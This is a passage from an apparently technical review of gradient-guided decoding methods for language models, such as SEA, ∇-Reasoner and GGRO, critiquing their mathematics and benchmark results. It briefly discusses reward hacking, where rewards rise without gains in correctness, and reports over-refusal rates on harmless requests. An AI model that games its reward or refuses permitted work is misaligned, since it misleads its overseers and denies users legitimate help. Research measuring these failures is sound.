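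On the image generator FLUX, Hwang and Sung's method reached about the same aesthetic score as the best earlier penalty method in 30% of the time. They also report higher target rewards without a loss on other measures of human preference, which provide an independent check for over-optimisation. Their claim that the method prevents reward hacking is stronger than the mathematics supports, because the method constrains each update but not the resulting noise vector. For example, ten identical noise-like updates add up to a vector ten times as long as one of them.

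Plausible noise can still produce an implausible image. *MIRA* (2025) proves that two noise vectors can be close together yet produce image distributions that are far apart, and recommends constraining the images directly. Constraining the output is easier for text, because a language model can compute the probability of the finished response, and a search can include that probability in its objective.

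## Keeping the search near probable text with likelihood terms and noise

Most gradient methods limit drift by adding the base model's log-probability to the reward and climbing the sum:

J(y) = log π₀(y | x) + α r(x, y)

Up to a constant, J is the logarithm of the tilted distribution. The weight α sets how much the reward counts relative to the likelihood. Making a response ten times less probable lowers its log-likelihood by log 10, or 2.3, so the change increases J only if it raises the reward by more than 2.3/α. Yuan and colleagues use α = 10 in SEA. With this weight, one point of reward offsets making the response 22,000 times less probable, so a large reward error can still outweigh the likelihood term.

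### What the likelihood term does to the text

Wang and colleagues split the gradient of log π₀ at each token into two parts. The first favours tokens that are probable under the base model given the earlier tokens, and the second favours tokens that make the later ones more probable. In the draft "dog run", the first part pushes "run" towards "runs", and the second pushes "dog" towards "dogs". Making both changes at once produces "dogs runs", so the likelihood term can have the same coordination problem as the reward. According to Wang and colleagues, previous gradient methods often left out the second part and corrected each token using only the tokens before it.

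Maximising likelihood can also make text bland or repetitive. Suppose a model gives one token probability 0.7 and another 0.3 at each of 100 positions, whatever came before. A typical sample contains about 70 copies of the first token and has a log-probability of about −61. The most probable sequence repeats the first token 100 times and has a log-probability of about −36. A search that increases log π₀ moves towards this repetition, although sampling from the model would almost never produce it.

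### Langevin dynamics

Sampling from the tilted distribution avoids this problem, because samples are typical of a distribution and its peak need not be. Langevin dynamics turns gradient ascent into a sampler by adding noise to every step:

z ← z + η∇J(z) + √(2η) ξ

Here η is the step size, and each entry of ξ is a fresh draw from the standard normal distribution. We can see why this works by picturing many copies of the search running at once, with density ρ. The gradient moves them uphill in a flow of ρ∇J, while the noise spreads them from crowded regions to empty ones in a flow of −∇ρ. The flows cancel when ∇ρ = ρ∇J, which holds if ρ is proportional to exp J.

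The noise has to be the right size. Suppose J = −z²/2, for which the correct long-run variance is 1, and η = 0.1. The correct noise has a standard deviation of √0.2, or about 0.45, and gives a variance of 1.05, slightly too high because the step size is finite. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 instead, the variance is only 0.05, and without noise every copy ends at the peak.

Langevin dynamics can also be slow, because the time it needs to cross a dip of depth h in J grows roughly as e^h. Suppose changing an answer from "no" to "yes" means passing through drafts whose reward is one point lower. With α = 10, the reward term alone makes the dip 10 deep, and e¹⁰ is about 22,000. The search would eventually cross the dip, but rarely within a few dozen steps.

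### Theorem 4.1 and its premises

In Theorem 4.1 of the ∇-Reasoner paper, Wang and colleagues connect this process to reinforcement learning. They start with responses drawn from the base model and let each follow

dy/dt = ∇J(y) + √2 × (Gaussian noise)

As time goes to infinity, the responses become samples from the optimum of KL-regularised reinforcement learning. Training reaches this optimum by changing the weights once for all prompts, while the process in the theorem moves each response separately. The printed proof contains sign errors, but the theorem is correct under its premises, none of which ∇-Reasoner satisfies.

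| Theorem 4.1 | ∇-Reasoner |
|---|---|
| The base model defines a density over continuous inputs | The base model gives probabilities only to sequences of real tokens |
| The search follows the exact gradient with respect to those inputs | The search changes logits using straight-through gradients |
| Noise acts at every moment | The optimisation adds no noise |
| The process runs until it converges | The optimisation takes 20 steps |

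Wang and colleagues state the extension to continuous inputs as an assumption. Even a natural extension can give the wrong probabilities. Suppose the tilted distribution gives token A probability 0.25 and token B probability 0.75. Let x be the share of B in a mixture of the two, and let the log-density rise linearly from A to B, so that the density is proportional to 3ˣ. If we sample x perfectly and round it to the nearer token, we get B 63% of the time instead of 75%.

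The density proportional to exp J may not exist in logit space. When the forward pass uses the token with the highest logit, multiplying every logit by ten leaves the text and J unchanged. Because J doesn't fall as the logits are scaled up, the integral of exp J over all logits is infinite, and a Langevin sampler has no probability distribution to converge to.

Replacing exact gradients with straight-through ones causes an error that more steps can't remove. In the example with J = −z²/2, a constant error of 0.5 in the gradient moves the long-run average from 0 to 0.5. Leaving out the noise has a larger effect, because the search then climbs towards a peak of J and the theorem, which depends on sampling, no longer applies.

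The settings also keep the search close to its starting point. ∇-Reasoner uses a version of Adam, an optimiser that divides each gradient entry by its recent typical size, so each step is about as large as the learning rate. The learning rate falls from 0.01 to 0.001 over the 20 steps, so a logit can move by roughly 0.1 in total. This lets a token overtake another that started at most about 1.25 times as likely. ∇-Reasoner samples from the changed logits, so shifts too small to change the ranking can still affect the outcome. But the optimisation stops far from convergence, so the benchmark results are not evidence for the theorem. Wang and colleagues describe optimising whole sequences as "notoriously unstable" and say that it often produces broken text.

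### Guidance that keeps the structure of the data

*Gradient Guidance for Diffusion Models* (Guo et al., 2024) studies another way of staying near the data. It assumes that the data lie in a linear subspace, a flat region with fewer dimensions than the space around it, and that a diffusion model has learned to recover data points from noisy versions of them.

Suppose the data lie along the horizontal axis of a plane and the reward is x₁ + 3x₂. The reward gradient is (1, 3), and its vertical component, which points away from the data, accounts for nine tenths of its squared length. One can instead use the diffusion model to predict the clean data point from a noisy input, then differentiate the prediction's reward with respect to that input. Moving the input vertically doesn't change the prediction, so this gradient is horizontal. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that this kind of guidance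 preserves the data's linear subspace structure, whereas adding the reward gradient directly can destroy it.

The proof limits the direction of the search but not its distance. For concave objectives, Guo and colleagues show that guiding a frozen model leads to the solution of a regularised problem, where the penalty for moving too far comes from the pre-training data. Text fits the assumptions behind these results only loosely. One-hot vectors of real tokens are isolated points, so a mixture of two valid sentences is usually not a sentence, and nobody has shown that reward models for language are concave. The result is a good reason to pass reward gradients through a model of the data, but it doesn't guarantee fluent text.

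### COLD

COLD, by Qin and colleagues, combined a fluency term with Langevin dynamics before general reward models were used for this purpose. It defines the energy of a sequence of soft tokens as the negative of a weighted sum of constraint scores, then searches for sequences with low energy. The constraints cover fluency, required keywords and agreement with the text that follows.

For each position, the fluency constraint is

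Σₖ π₀(k | earlier soft tokens) log pₖ

where p is the softmax of the logits being optimised. If the earlier tokens stay fixed, its gradient for logit k is π₀(k) − pₖ, so it pulls p towards the base model's distribution. The ordinary likelihood term behaves differently. If p starts at the base model's own probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, COLD's gradient is zero. The straight-through gradient of log π₀, counting only the part from earlier tokens, is 0.31, −0.16 and −0.15. It makes the most probable token more probable still, which is how likelihood terms produce bland text.

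COLD's constraint avoids this sharpening, but the soft tokens can still mix several sentences. For example, an equal blend of "dog" and "dogs" followed by an equal blend of "runs" and "run" can satisfy the constraint. Choosing the top token at each position could then give "dog run". Qin and colleagues therefore convert the result to text from left to right. At each position, COLD takes the base model's k most probable next tokens, given the tokens already chosen, and picks the one with the highest optimised logit.

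This filter can be very strict. In one task, COLD had to write the missing middle sentence of a short story, using k = 2 and a search over ten tokens. Apart from keywords, which COLD could always choose, that left at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences. The filter seems to account for much of COLD's fluency. When Qin and colleagues raised k from 2 to 100, the average human rating for grammar fell from 4.38 to 3.80 on a five-point scale, while the rating for overall coherence hardly changed, from 2.92 to 2.84.

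For the last three quarters of its search, COLD adds less than a quarter of the noise that correct sampling requires. The step size is 0.1 throughout the 2,000 steps, which calls for noise of 0.45. Qin and colleagues start with noise of 1 and reduce it to 0.1 by step 500 and 0.01 by step 1,500 (reading their σ as a standard deviation). They describe this as a move from exploration to optimisation, which fits the method better than their claim that it samples from the distribution defined by the energy.

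Fluency also trades off against the other constraints. On a task that required sentences containing given words, COLD included 94.5% of the words, compared with 91.0% for NeuroLogic, a form of beam search designed for such tasks. But COLD's text was less fluent, with a perplexity of 55 compared with 29 and a human fluency rating of 2.07 out of 3 compared with 2.53. In the story task, removing the keyword constraint raised the grammar rating from 4.17 to 4.54 but lowered the overall coherence rating from 2.83 to 2.69.

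Some later methods searched over variables other than logits. *Gradient-based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* (Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov, 2022) optimised token embeddings, which have far fewer dimensions. *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing* (Pynadath and Zhang, 2025) used gradients to sample real tokens, then biased ordinary decoding towards them. SEA still optimised logits, as COLD did.

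### How SEA turns a draft into an answer

SEA starts from responses written by the base model. The logits behind these responses become the starting points of four separate searches, or chains. Each chain repeats the update

z ← z + η∇[log π₀(y | x) + α r(x, y)] + noise

Yuan and colleagues put a minus sign before the gradient. With their definition of the energy, that would lower both the probability and the reward, so they must have intended gradient ascent. The gradient reaches the logits through the straight-through estimator.

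Like ∇-Reasoner, SEA uses Adam, which changes the distribution the chain would approach. Adam also weakens the protection that the factor pᵢ gives against improbable tokens, because it rescales each entry separately and so moves a logit with a tiny but consistent gradient almost as fast as any other. To limit this risk, SEA masks out all but the base model's k most probable tokens. Yuan and colleagues set k to 10 for safety and truthfulness and to 1,000 for mathematics.

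SEA then applies the same top-k idea when it converts the final logits into text. Because the search cannot change the length of the response, this draft may stop in mid-sentence or contain redundant text. SEA therefore has the base model write the final answer from the optimised draft, with instructions to finish incomplete sentences, remove repetition and improve fluency while keeping the meaning.

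### SEA's results

Yuan and colleagues used GRM, a three-billion-parameter reward model. The table shows the percentage of answers that were harmful on AdvBench and correct on the other tests. The "base" versions had received supervised fine-tuning but no preference training.

| Test | Model | Unmodified | Best-of-64 | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (lower is better) | 1B base | 65.96 | 43.85 | 5.58 |
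| AdvBench (lower is better) | 3B base | 50.77 | 28.27 | 6.92 |
| AdvBench (lower is better) | 8B base | 14.42 | 8.85 | 3.85 |
| TruthfulQA | 1B base | 59.0 | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| GSM8K | 1B Instruct | 32.0 | 57.0 | 58.0 |
| MATH | 1B Instruct | 27.5 | 16.0 | 32.0 |

A separate classifier measured large safety gains, but it checks only for harmful content, so a vague or clumsy answer can pass. In one published example, the unmodified model gave a long answer about manipulating share prices, while SEA produced two general sentences saying that this is illegal and harmful. SEA's answer is better, but it is so short and general that it barely tests coherence.

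The mathematics results are much weaker. On GSM8K, SEA solved 116 of 200 problems and best-of-64 solved 114, even though SEA's average reward was far higher (7.28 against 1.78). One would expect this if the search raised the reward mostly in ways unrelated to correctness.

On MATH, SEA solved nine more problems out of 200 than the unmodified model, a difference of about one standard error. Best-of-8 had a lower average reward than the single unmodified answer (4.84 against 6.19), which cannot happen on average if both use the same sampling method. Yuan and colleagues probably decoded the unmodified answers differently, perhaps greedily, so the comparison with best-of-64 is hard to interpret.

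SEA makes most of its gains early. On the 8B base model, SEA took 9.2 seconds per answer with four chains of 50 steps, compared with 7.3 seconds for best-of-64. Cutting SEA to 10 steps reduced the time to 5.8 seconds and raised the harmful rate from 3.85% to 4.04%, a difference of one answer in 520. The small effect of the other 40 steps suggests that SEA doesn't depend on Langevin dynamics reaching its long-run distribution.

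### Which parts of SEA matter

Yuan and colleagues removed one component at a time, using the 1B base model on AdvBench.

| Version | Harmful, four chains (%) | Average reward, four chains | Harmful, one chain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SEA | 5.58 | −5.61 | 13.65 |
| Random starting logits | 4.04 | −6.33 | 11.73 |
| No reward | 19.62 | −7.26 | 31.15 |
| No likelihood term | 12.69 | −6.46 | 25.38 |
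| No noise | 6.73 | −5.73 | 17.31 |

The likelihood term helps. Without it, the harmful rate more than doubled and the average reward fell. The search was then optimising only for reward, so the reward should have risen if the optimisation had worked. The search probably drifted to drafts that the decoder and the rewriting step could not turn into a good answer.

The noise made less difference. With four chains, removing it added six harmful answers out of 520, which could easily be chance. With one chain, it added 19, so noise may help when there is only one starting point. Neither result shows that SEA samples from the tilted distribution.

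Starting from random logits reduced the harmful rate slightly. Yuan and colleagues point out that the model's own answers to these requests are often harmful, so they make poor starting points. On TruthfulQA, where the model's own answers are more useful, a random start lowered the truthful rate from 78% to 70%.

The most surprising result is that the harmful rate still fell from 65.96% to 19.62% without the reward, about three quarters of SEA's total improvement. Choosing the best of four chains cannot explain all of this, because a single chain without the reward still lowered the rate to 31.15%. Yuan and colleagues credit the random walk, which lets the search explore more responses. The rewriting step could also be responsible, since a model that has to revise a harmful answer may soften it or refuse. Yuan and colleagues did not test SEA without rewriting, or apply the same rewriting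 to unmodified answers, so the ablation cannot separate these explanations.

A weaker reward model reduced the benefit of the reward gradient but did not remove it. With FsfairX, which ranked 51st for safety on a public benchmark where GRM ranked 10th, the harmful rate was 10.58%, about double the rate with GRM and about half the rate with no reward.

### How far SEA moves from the base model

To check for over-optimisation, Yuan and colleagues had three language models judge the answers. SEA's win rates were 90% to 93%, compared with 71% to 76% for best-of-256. The search did not use these judges, so the results are good evidence that the final answers improved on the prompts tested.

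Yuan and colleagues also report a KL divergence of 3.91 nats for SEA, close to the 3.86 nats of best-of-128, and conclude that SEA's reward hacking is no more severe. The best-of-N values match the formula log N − (N−1)/N, but they do not explain how they obtained the value for SEA. That value fits poorly with another of their measurements. For one AdvBench request, they compared the optimised and initial token distributions at each position, and the divergence settled at around 5 nats at most positions and came close to 8 near the end.

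Best-of-64 moves the distribution of whole responses by at most 3.2 nats. Adding 5 nats for each of the 49 positions in the example gives about 245 nats for SEA. Best-of-N would need roughly 10¹⁰⁷ samples to move that far. The sum probably overstates SEA's drift, because the base model would adjust its later predictions after an early change. For example, a refusal becomes much more likely once a response begins with "However". The divergence was also measured before rewriting, which may bring the answer back towards probable text. Still, the whole-response figure of 3.91 is weak evidence that SEA stays close to the base model, because it is smaller than the reported divergence at a typical single position.

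In the same example, the token that gained the most probability at the first position was "However", which rose from 0.02% to 0.26%. If that was the largest gain, a divergence of 5 nats is possible only if the lost probability spread over dozens of tokens, and more likely hundreds. In that case, the search flattened the distribution as well as shifting it towards a refusal. Such a flat distribution gives little guidance about which exact word to write, so much of the wording would depend on the top-k mask and the rewriting step.

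### The 2026 re-test

Lin and Zhang used SEA as a baseline for their method, GGRO. They paired an instruction-tuned 8B Llama model with an 8B Skywork reward model, and an instruction-tuned 3B Llama model with GRM. Their SEA scores include the rewriting step. HEx-PHI measures harmful answers in an adversarial setting, and XSTest measures refusals of harmless requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the helpfulness of the answers for HH-RLHF.

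| Test | 8B unmodified | 8B SEA | 8B best-of-64 | 3B unmodified | 3B SEA | 3B best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI, % (lower is better) | 54.0 | 42.2 | 34.3 | 67.8 | 64.1 | 65.9 |
| XSTest, % (lower is better) | 6.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| HH-RLHF score | 8.03 | 7.34 | 8.67 | 7.66 | 6.89 | 8.11 |
| ARC-Challenge, % correct | 84.0 | 87.8 | 92.8 | 80.0 | 76.0 | 86.0 |
| MMLU-Pro, % correct | 44.1 | 49.9 | 52.5 | 39.5 | 30.7 | 44.2 |

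With the 8B model, SEA improved on the unmodified answers in every test except helpfulness. With the 3B model, it improved only on HEx-PHI, and its MMLU-Pro accuracy fell by almost nine points, many times the variation between runs of about one point. Best-of-64 did better than SEA in nine of the ten comparisons. In the tenth, HEx-PHI with the 3B model, the difference was about the size of the variation between runs.

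Lin and Zhang attribute these results to the incoherent and inconsistent text that changing logits directly often produces. They say the base model can repair this text only as well as its own abilities allow, so the problem affects the weaker model more. They do not report measuring the raw drafts' coherence separately. However, SEA's rewriting prompt shows that Yuan and colleagues had to deal with similar faults, and some remain in their published examples, such as a finished answer about CERN that describes a particle "predicted but the Standard Model".

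Some of the disagreement probably comes from what the tests measure, since an awkward refusal counts as a success on AdvBench but earns a low helpfulness score. SEA's largest improvements also came from base models, which had more to gain because they answered most harmful requests. An instruction-tuned model already writes good answers, and disturbing its draft can make them worse. This would explain the lower helpfulness scores, but not why SEA raised GSM8K accuracy from 32% to 58% for a 1B Instruct model and lowered MMLU-Pro accuracy for a 3B one.

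The reward model is unlikely to explain that difference, since both experiments used GRM. The settings are a more plausible cause. Yuan and colleagues found that the softmax temperature and top-k mask size were crucial, and Lin and Zhang do not list either for SEA. They also mention one starting response, not four. In the AdvBench ablation, going from four chains to one raised the harmful rate from 5.58% to 13.65%. Lin and Zhang did tune their baselines with a grid search, but they may still have given SEA less attention than its inventors did.

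Different settings may not account for the whole gap. Yuan and colleagues report no successful attacks on SEA with the 1B Instruct model in an adversarial test on 50 AdvBench requests. In a similar test on HEx-PHI, Lin and Zhang found a success rate of 64.1% with the 3B model from the same family. The tests used different requests and may have used different standards for counting an answer as harmful, but these differences seem unlikely to explain such a large gap by themselves.

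Researchers could narrow down the cause of SEA's gains by scoring its raw drafts, its rewritten drafts and rewritten versions of the unmodified answers on the same prompts. If the two rewritten sets scored equally well, the rewriting would explain the gains. If the raw drafts already contained better reasoning or safer content in clumsy language, more of the gains would be due to the reward gradient.

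## Changing a few tokens and returning to ordinary decoding

SEA changes every position of a draft and then relies on the base model to repair the wording. Other methods use the reward gradient to propose a change to only one or a few tokens. The base model then generates the text that follows as usual, and the reward model scores the result. The decoder keeps the change only if the result scores better than the alternatives.

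Changing a few tokens and then decoding normally avoids several problems of logit ascent. First-order predictions are most reliable for a single change, and the base model conditions on the new token when generating the next one, so it can write "run" after "dogs". Because the reward model scores the actual text at the end, a wrong prediction usually wastes time without harming the answer. This final scoring can detect errors in the gradient but not in the reward model itself.

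### Forerunners that bias ordinary decoding

Liu, Khalifa and Wang (2023), in *BOLT*, add adjustable biases to the base model's logits and otherwise decode as usual. At position t of a response with L tokens, the decoder picks the token with the highest value of

zₜ + (1 − t/L) bₜ

where zₜ stands for the base model's logits, given the tokens chosen so far, and bₜ for the biases. The weight falls along the response because a change to an early token already affects everything after it. After each complete draft, BOLT computes an energy that is low when the text is fluent and has the desired property. It sends the gradient of this energy back through all the decoding steps with the straight-through estimator and updates the biases. For sentiment control, it does this up to eight times and returns the draft with the lowest energy, so selection was already part of the method.

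COLD's search changes the logits directly, while BOLT has the base model recompute them after every token, so the rest of the text can adapt. When Liu and colleagues asked for text with a positive or negative tone, BOLT produced 13.8 tokens per second and COLD produced 2.0. Human judges chose BOLT's text as the most fluent in 74.4% of cases when comparing it with text from two other methods, but COLD was not included in that comparison.

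Ordinary decoding preserves fluency less well when the constraints are hard to satisfy. In a task with an average of 4.5 required words per sentence, BOLT often needed many more iterations, and its perplexity was 34.6, compared with 18.6 for COLD. Liu and colleagues attribute the higher perplexity to the longer optimisation, which they say disrupts the base model's output. To avoid mismatched vocabularies, they trained their classifiers with the language model's tokenizer and embeddings. This is practical for a small classifier but takes a lot of compute for a large reward model.

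*Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing* (Pynadath and Zhang, 2025) replaces the continuous biases with real tokens. Its method, DAB, alternates between two steps.

1. At each position of the current response, DAB computes the derivative gⱼ of the constraint score for every token j. It then draws a "bias token" with probability proportional to exp(gⱼ/τ), except that the token already there gets an exponent of zero.
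2. The base model decodes the response again from left to right. At each position, the decoder lowers every token's logit by an amount proportional to the squared distance between that token's embedding and the bias token's.

The bias tokens pull the text towards their meaning but do not have to form a sentence. After several rounds, DAB returns the response with the best constraint score. DAB computes the gradient from the finished response without passing it back through decoding, so it is faster than BOLT (23.2 tokens per second against 9.5). In sentiment control, DAB's text had an average probability of 0.89 of being positive according to an outside classifier, compared with 0.75 for BOLT, but its perplexity was slightly higher (11.8 against 9.9). BOLT's perplexity got worse as the search continued, while DAB's stayed stable.

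DAB's rule for drawing tokens is flawed because it omits gᵢ from the predicted gain of replacing token i with token j, which is gⱼ − gᵢ. Suppose the current token has a derivative of 5 and two alternatives have derivatives of 3 and 4. Both swaps should lower the score, by 2 and 1, but the rule gives the alternatives exponents of 3/τ and 4/τ and the current token an exponent of zero. The rule ranks the alternatives correctly but does not show whether either is better than the current token. A method that uses it therefore needs to score the new text before accepting it.

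### How ∇-Reasoner chooses one token

BOLT and DAB use small classifiers and simple constraints. ∇-Reasoner uses a general reward model and applies it to mathematics. It runs gradient ascent on the logits of a whole draft but takes only the next token from the result.

1. The base model writes a complete response, and the method keeps its logits.
2. If the first token's entropy is below 0.25, or the gradient for its logits has a length below 8, the method keeps the token and moves on to the next position.
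3. Otherwise, it runs 20 steps of logit ascent on the log-likelihood plus the weighted reward, changing the logits at every remaining position.
4. It samples a new first token from the changed logits. If this is the same token as before, the method keeps it and moves on.
5. If the token is different, the base model writes a new continuation from it to the end.
6. The reward model scores both complete responses. The new token and its continuation replace the old ones only if they score higher.
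7. The method fixes the first token and repeats the procedure at the next position, using the surviving response as its draft. Once the base model has written eight responses, the method stops and returns the survivor.

An entropy of 0.25 corresponds to two tokens with probabilities of about 93% and 7%. Skipping more confident positions makes sense because the factor pᵢ leaves the alternatives with very small gradients. Wang and colleagues report that the two checks in step 2 avoided 89.2% of the optimisations.

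They also save the derivatives with respect to the tokens and reuse them until the highest logit at some position changes. Reusing them introduces no error, because the two networks receive only the top token at each position. This avoided 63.8% of the model calls for gradients, so a typical run of 20 steps follows about seven different gradients. Without these savings, an answer could take several hours.

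In one published example, a man buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raises its value by 150%. The base model calculated the new value as 80,000 × 1.5 = 120,000 and reported a loss. ∇-Reasoner replaced the multiplication sign with a plus sign, and the base model began a new calculation from there. A later change from "120" to "200" corrected the total and led to the intended profit of $70,000.

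∇-Reasoner selects its answer much as best-of-N does. It keeps a new response only if that response scores higher than the current one, so the final answer is the highest-scoring of about eight complete responses. Best-of-8 draws its responses independently, whereas each new response in ∇-Reasoner shares its beginning with the best one so far, and the gradient influences the token at which they separate.

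### ∇-Reasoner's accuracy

The table gives each method's percentage of correct answers on MATH-500 (500 problems from the MATH dataset) and on problems from two American competitions, the AMC and the harder AIME.

| Test | Qwen-2.5-7B, best-of-8 | ∇-Reasoner | Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, best-of-8 | ∇-Reasoner | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, best-of-8 | ∇-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 70.2 | 71.0 | 77.8 | 80.4 | 52.2 | 55.8 |
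| AMC | 50.1 | 51.5 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 26.1 | 28.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 22.5 | 23.3 | 22.5 | 26.6 | – | – |
| AIME 2025 | 13.3 | 15.0 | 18.3 | 20.0 | – | – |

∇-Reasoner did better in all ten comparisons, so it probably has a real advantage, but most of the differences are small. On MATH-500 with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, it solved 402 problems and best-of-8 solved 389. Wang and colleagues ran this test only once, and the difference is about one standard error if we treat the two results as independent.

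The AIME has only 30 problems a year. Wang and colleagues ran it four times, so the scores of 26.6% and 22.5% correspond to 32 and 27 correct answers in 120 attempts. Four attempts at the same problem also provide less evidence than attempts at four different problems.

Self-consistency draws eight responses and returns the most common final answer, without using a reward model. In Wang and colleagues' AIME 2025 results, it scored 22.5% with an instruction-tuned model, and ∇-Reasoner scored 20.0%. This contradicts their statement that ∇-Reasoner leads every other method on all the benchmarks with the instruction-tuned models. Self-consistency also led on AIME 2025 with the Qwen base model, by 20.0% to 15.0%.

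Increasing the reward model from 4 to 8 billion parameters made little difference. Accuracy rose from 80.4% to 80.8% on MATH-500, a gain of two problems, and from 56.8% to 57.1% on AMC. Wang and colleagues conclude that the smaller model is good enough, which seems reasonable for these tests.

### What "model calls" leave out

Wang and colleagues measure computation in model calls and report reductions of up to 40.2%. Generating one token counts as one call, and so does a parallel pass over a whole response. But a pass over 1,000 tokens takes roughly 1,000 times as much arithmetic as generating one token, so this measure understates the computation used by a method that replaces generation with parallel passes.

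On 83 AMC problems, ∇-Reasoner used 2.46 × 10¹⁷ floating-point operations, about 26 times the 9.54 × 10¹⁵ used by best-of-8. The estimated running times were much closer, at 152 seconds for ∇-Reasoner and 136 for best-of-8, because GPUs handle parallel passes efficiently. Those times come from replaying recorded workloads on eight H200 GPUs under ideal batching, so an ordinary deployment could be slower.

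∇-Reasoner may therefore suit a user who wants one answer quickly and has spare computing capacity. For a service that runs its GPUs at full load, the total number of operations matters more than speed. The same number of operations would generate about 200 ordinary responses per problem. Accuracy with best-of-200 might be higher or lower than with best-of-8, depending on how accurately the reward model chooses among that many responses.

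### Are the rejection rates comparable?

To show that the gradient improves the proposals, Wang and colleagues measured how often a new response failed to beat the current one. With the gradient, this rejection rate was 32.8% for the Qwen base model, 28.9% for the instruction-tuned version and 40.1% for Llama, compared with 65.9% to 66.9% for plain resampling.

A symmetry argument gives the theoretical rate for plain resampling. If n responses are independent draws without ties, each is equally likely to be the best, so the nth sets a new record with probability 1/n. In eight draws, the expected number of records is

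H₈ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8 = 2.72

and the rejection rate is 1 − H₈/8 = 66.0%. This counts the first response as accepted, although there was nothing for it to beat. Leaving it out gives 5.28 rejections in seven trials, or 75.5%. Wang and colleagues describe ∇-Reasoner's rate as the share of optimised candidates that fail, which suggests that they did leave out its first response. In that case, the true gap is even wider than the published one.

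The shared beginnings have the opposite effect. With plain resampling, the eighth response must score higher than the best of seven complete responses. ∇-Reasoner keeps the beginning of the best response and rewrites only the rest. If it did this without a gradient, drawing the new token from the unchanged logits, the first rewrite would have an even chance of scoring higher, because the old and new continuations would come from the same distribution. Later rewrites would have somewhat worse odds, because they would be compared with a continuation that had already scored higher than another. But part of that continuation would by then belong to the shared beginning, which would reduce the advantage of the old text over the new. Branching without a gradient could therefore have a rejection rate anywhere from 50% to about 75%.

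The published rates are below this range, but the gradient may not explain all of the difference. With Wang and colleagues' settings, a logit can move by only about 0.1, and the sampling temperature is 0.5. If two tokens start out equally likely, the optimisation can shift their probabilities only to about 60% and 40%. Even if the gradient always favours the better token and that token alone decides the reward, about 40% of switches will still go from the better token to the worse one. The rates for the two Qwen models are well below 40%, so the counting method or some unreported detail has probably lowered them.

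### How GGRO nudges uncertain tokens

GGRO, by Lin and Zhang, combines DAB's way of choosing tokens with an entropy trigger. It builds on nudging, which inserts tokens from a small aligned model wherever a larger base model is uncertain. GGRO doesn't require an aligned model because it uses the reward gradient to suggest tokens.

1. The base model always takes its most probable token until the entropy of the next one reaches a threshold. The text up to that point is the first version of a segment.
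2. The reward model scores the text, and its gradient at the segment's first position determines a "nudging token".
3. The base model writes a new version of the segment that begins with this token and stops at the next uncertain position.
4. The method repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has up to eight versions. It keeps the one with the highest reward and starts the next segment.

Lin and Zhang set the entropy threshold to 1.5 for safety and helpfulness, which corresponds to a choice among about four equally likely tokens, and to 2.0 for reasoning, which corresponds to about seven. The entropy is already above the threshold at the start of a new segment, so the printed pseudocode would end the first version immediately. The actual code presumably takes one ordinary token first.

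GGRO scores unfinished responses, whereas ∇-Reasoner completes every response before scoring it. GGRO therefore generates much less text, but reward models are often unreliable on partial responses. Lin and Zhang cite earlier evidence that segments split at high-entropy positions tend to be complete in meaning, and that their scores correlate strongly with the final reward. Short segments also make the gradient's first-order prediction more reliable, because when GGRO replaces the first token of a segment, only a few later tokens can make the prediction wrong.

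GGRO takes the gradient with respect to the tokens, not the logits, so it lacks the factor pᵢ that shrinks the gradient for improbable tokens. Lin and Zhang restrict the choice to 25 candidates, which they describe as the top tokens under the gradient-based distribution. This restriction would have no effect, because the highest-ranked of those 25 is also the highest-ranked in the whole vocabulary. They may have meant the base model's 25 most probable tokens, in which case the restriction would matter a great deal, because it would exclude nudges that are improbable under the base model.

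### A sign error in the printed formula

DAB's rule favours tokens that increase the function f, and Pynadath and Zhang define f so that higher values are better. Lin and Zhang call f an energy and set it to minus the reward, f = −R. Substituting this into DAB's rule gives their formula for the nudging token, which chooses the token j that maximises

exp(−gⱼ)

where gⱼ is now the derivative of the reward. (The token already in place again has an exponent of zero.) If two alternatives have derivatives of 2 and −2, the formula gives them weights of 0.14 and 7.4. It therefore chooses the one that should lower the reward.

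The derivation in Lin and Zhang's appendix confirms the mistake. It starts from a distribution proportional to exp(U) and moves in the direction that increases U. With f in place of U, the method should set f = R and pick the token with the largest gⱼ. Lin and Zhang also write, in the text around the formula, that nudging tokens should increase the reward.

The code probably uses the right sign for the gradient. On 50 MMLU-Pro questions, GGRO's candidate segments had higher average rewards than segments sampled without the gradient, which would be unlikely if the search were going in the wrong direction.

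### GGRO's results

The table compares GGRO with best-of-64 in the experiments where Lin and Zhang re-tested SEA. The ± values are standard deviations over four runs.

| Test | 8B best-of-64 | 8B GGRO | 3B best-of-64 | 3B GGRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI, % harmful (lower is better) | 34.3 ± 1.4 | 26.2 ± 0.8 | 65.9 ± 1.8 | 59.4 ± 1.5 |
| XSTest, % refused (lower is better) | 0.4 | 3.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
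| HH-RLHF score | 8.67 | 8.75 | 8.11 | 8.11 |
| ARC-Challenge, % correct | 92.8 ± 1.3 | 94.3 ± 0.8 | 86.0 ± 1.6 | 86.0 ± 1.2 |
| MMLU-Pro, % correct | 52.5 ± 0.5 | 54.0 ± 0.7 | 44.2 ± 0.8 | 44.6 ± 1.1 |

The improvement on HEx-PHI is large for the 8B model. On 100 requests to Qwen3-8B, a model from another family, GGRO also reduced harmful answers from 25% to 11%, compared with 14% for best-of-64. It refused more harmless requests than best-of-64 but fewer than the unmodified 8B model, which refused 6.0%. Many of these refusals concerned private details of fictional characters, such as Minnie Mouse's home address.

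The other gains are small or absent. The MMLU-Pro test had 210 questions, so the 8B model's difference of 1.5 points is about three questions. In 150 direct comparisons of helpfulness judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GGRO won 68 (45.3%) and best-of-64 won 67 (44.7%).

Lin and Zhang infer from the weaker results with the 3B model that GGRO benefits from a larger base model. But the 3B experiments also used a different, weaker reward model, so poorer gradients could equally be the cause.

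### Removing parts of GGRO

Lin and Zhang tested three altered versions with the 8B model.

| Version | HEx-PHI, % harmful | ARC-Challenge, % correct | MMLU-Pro, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
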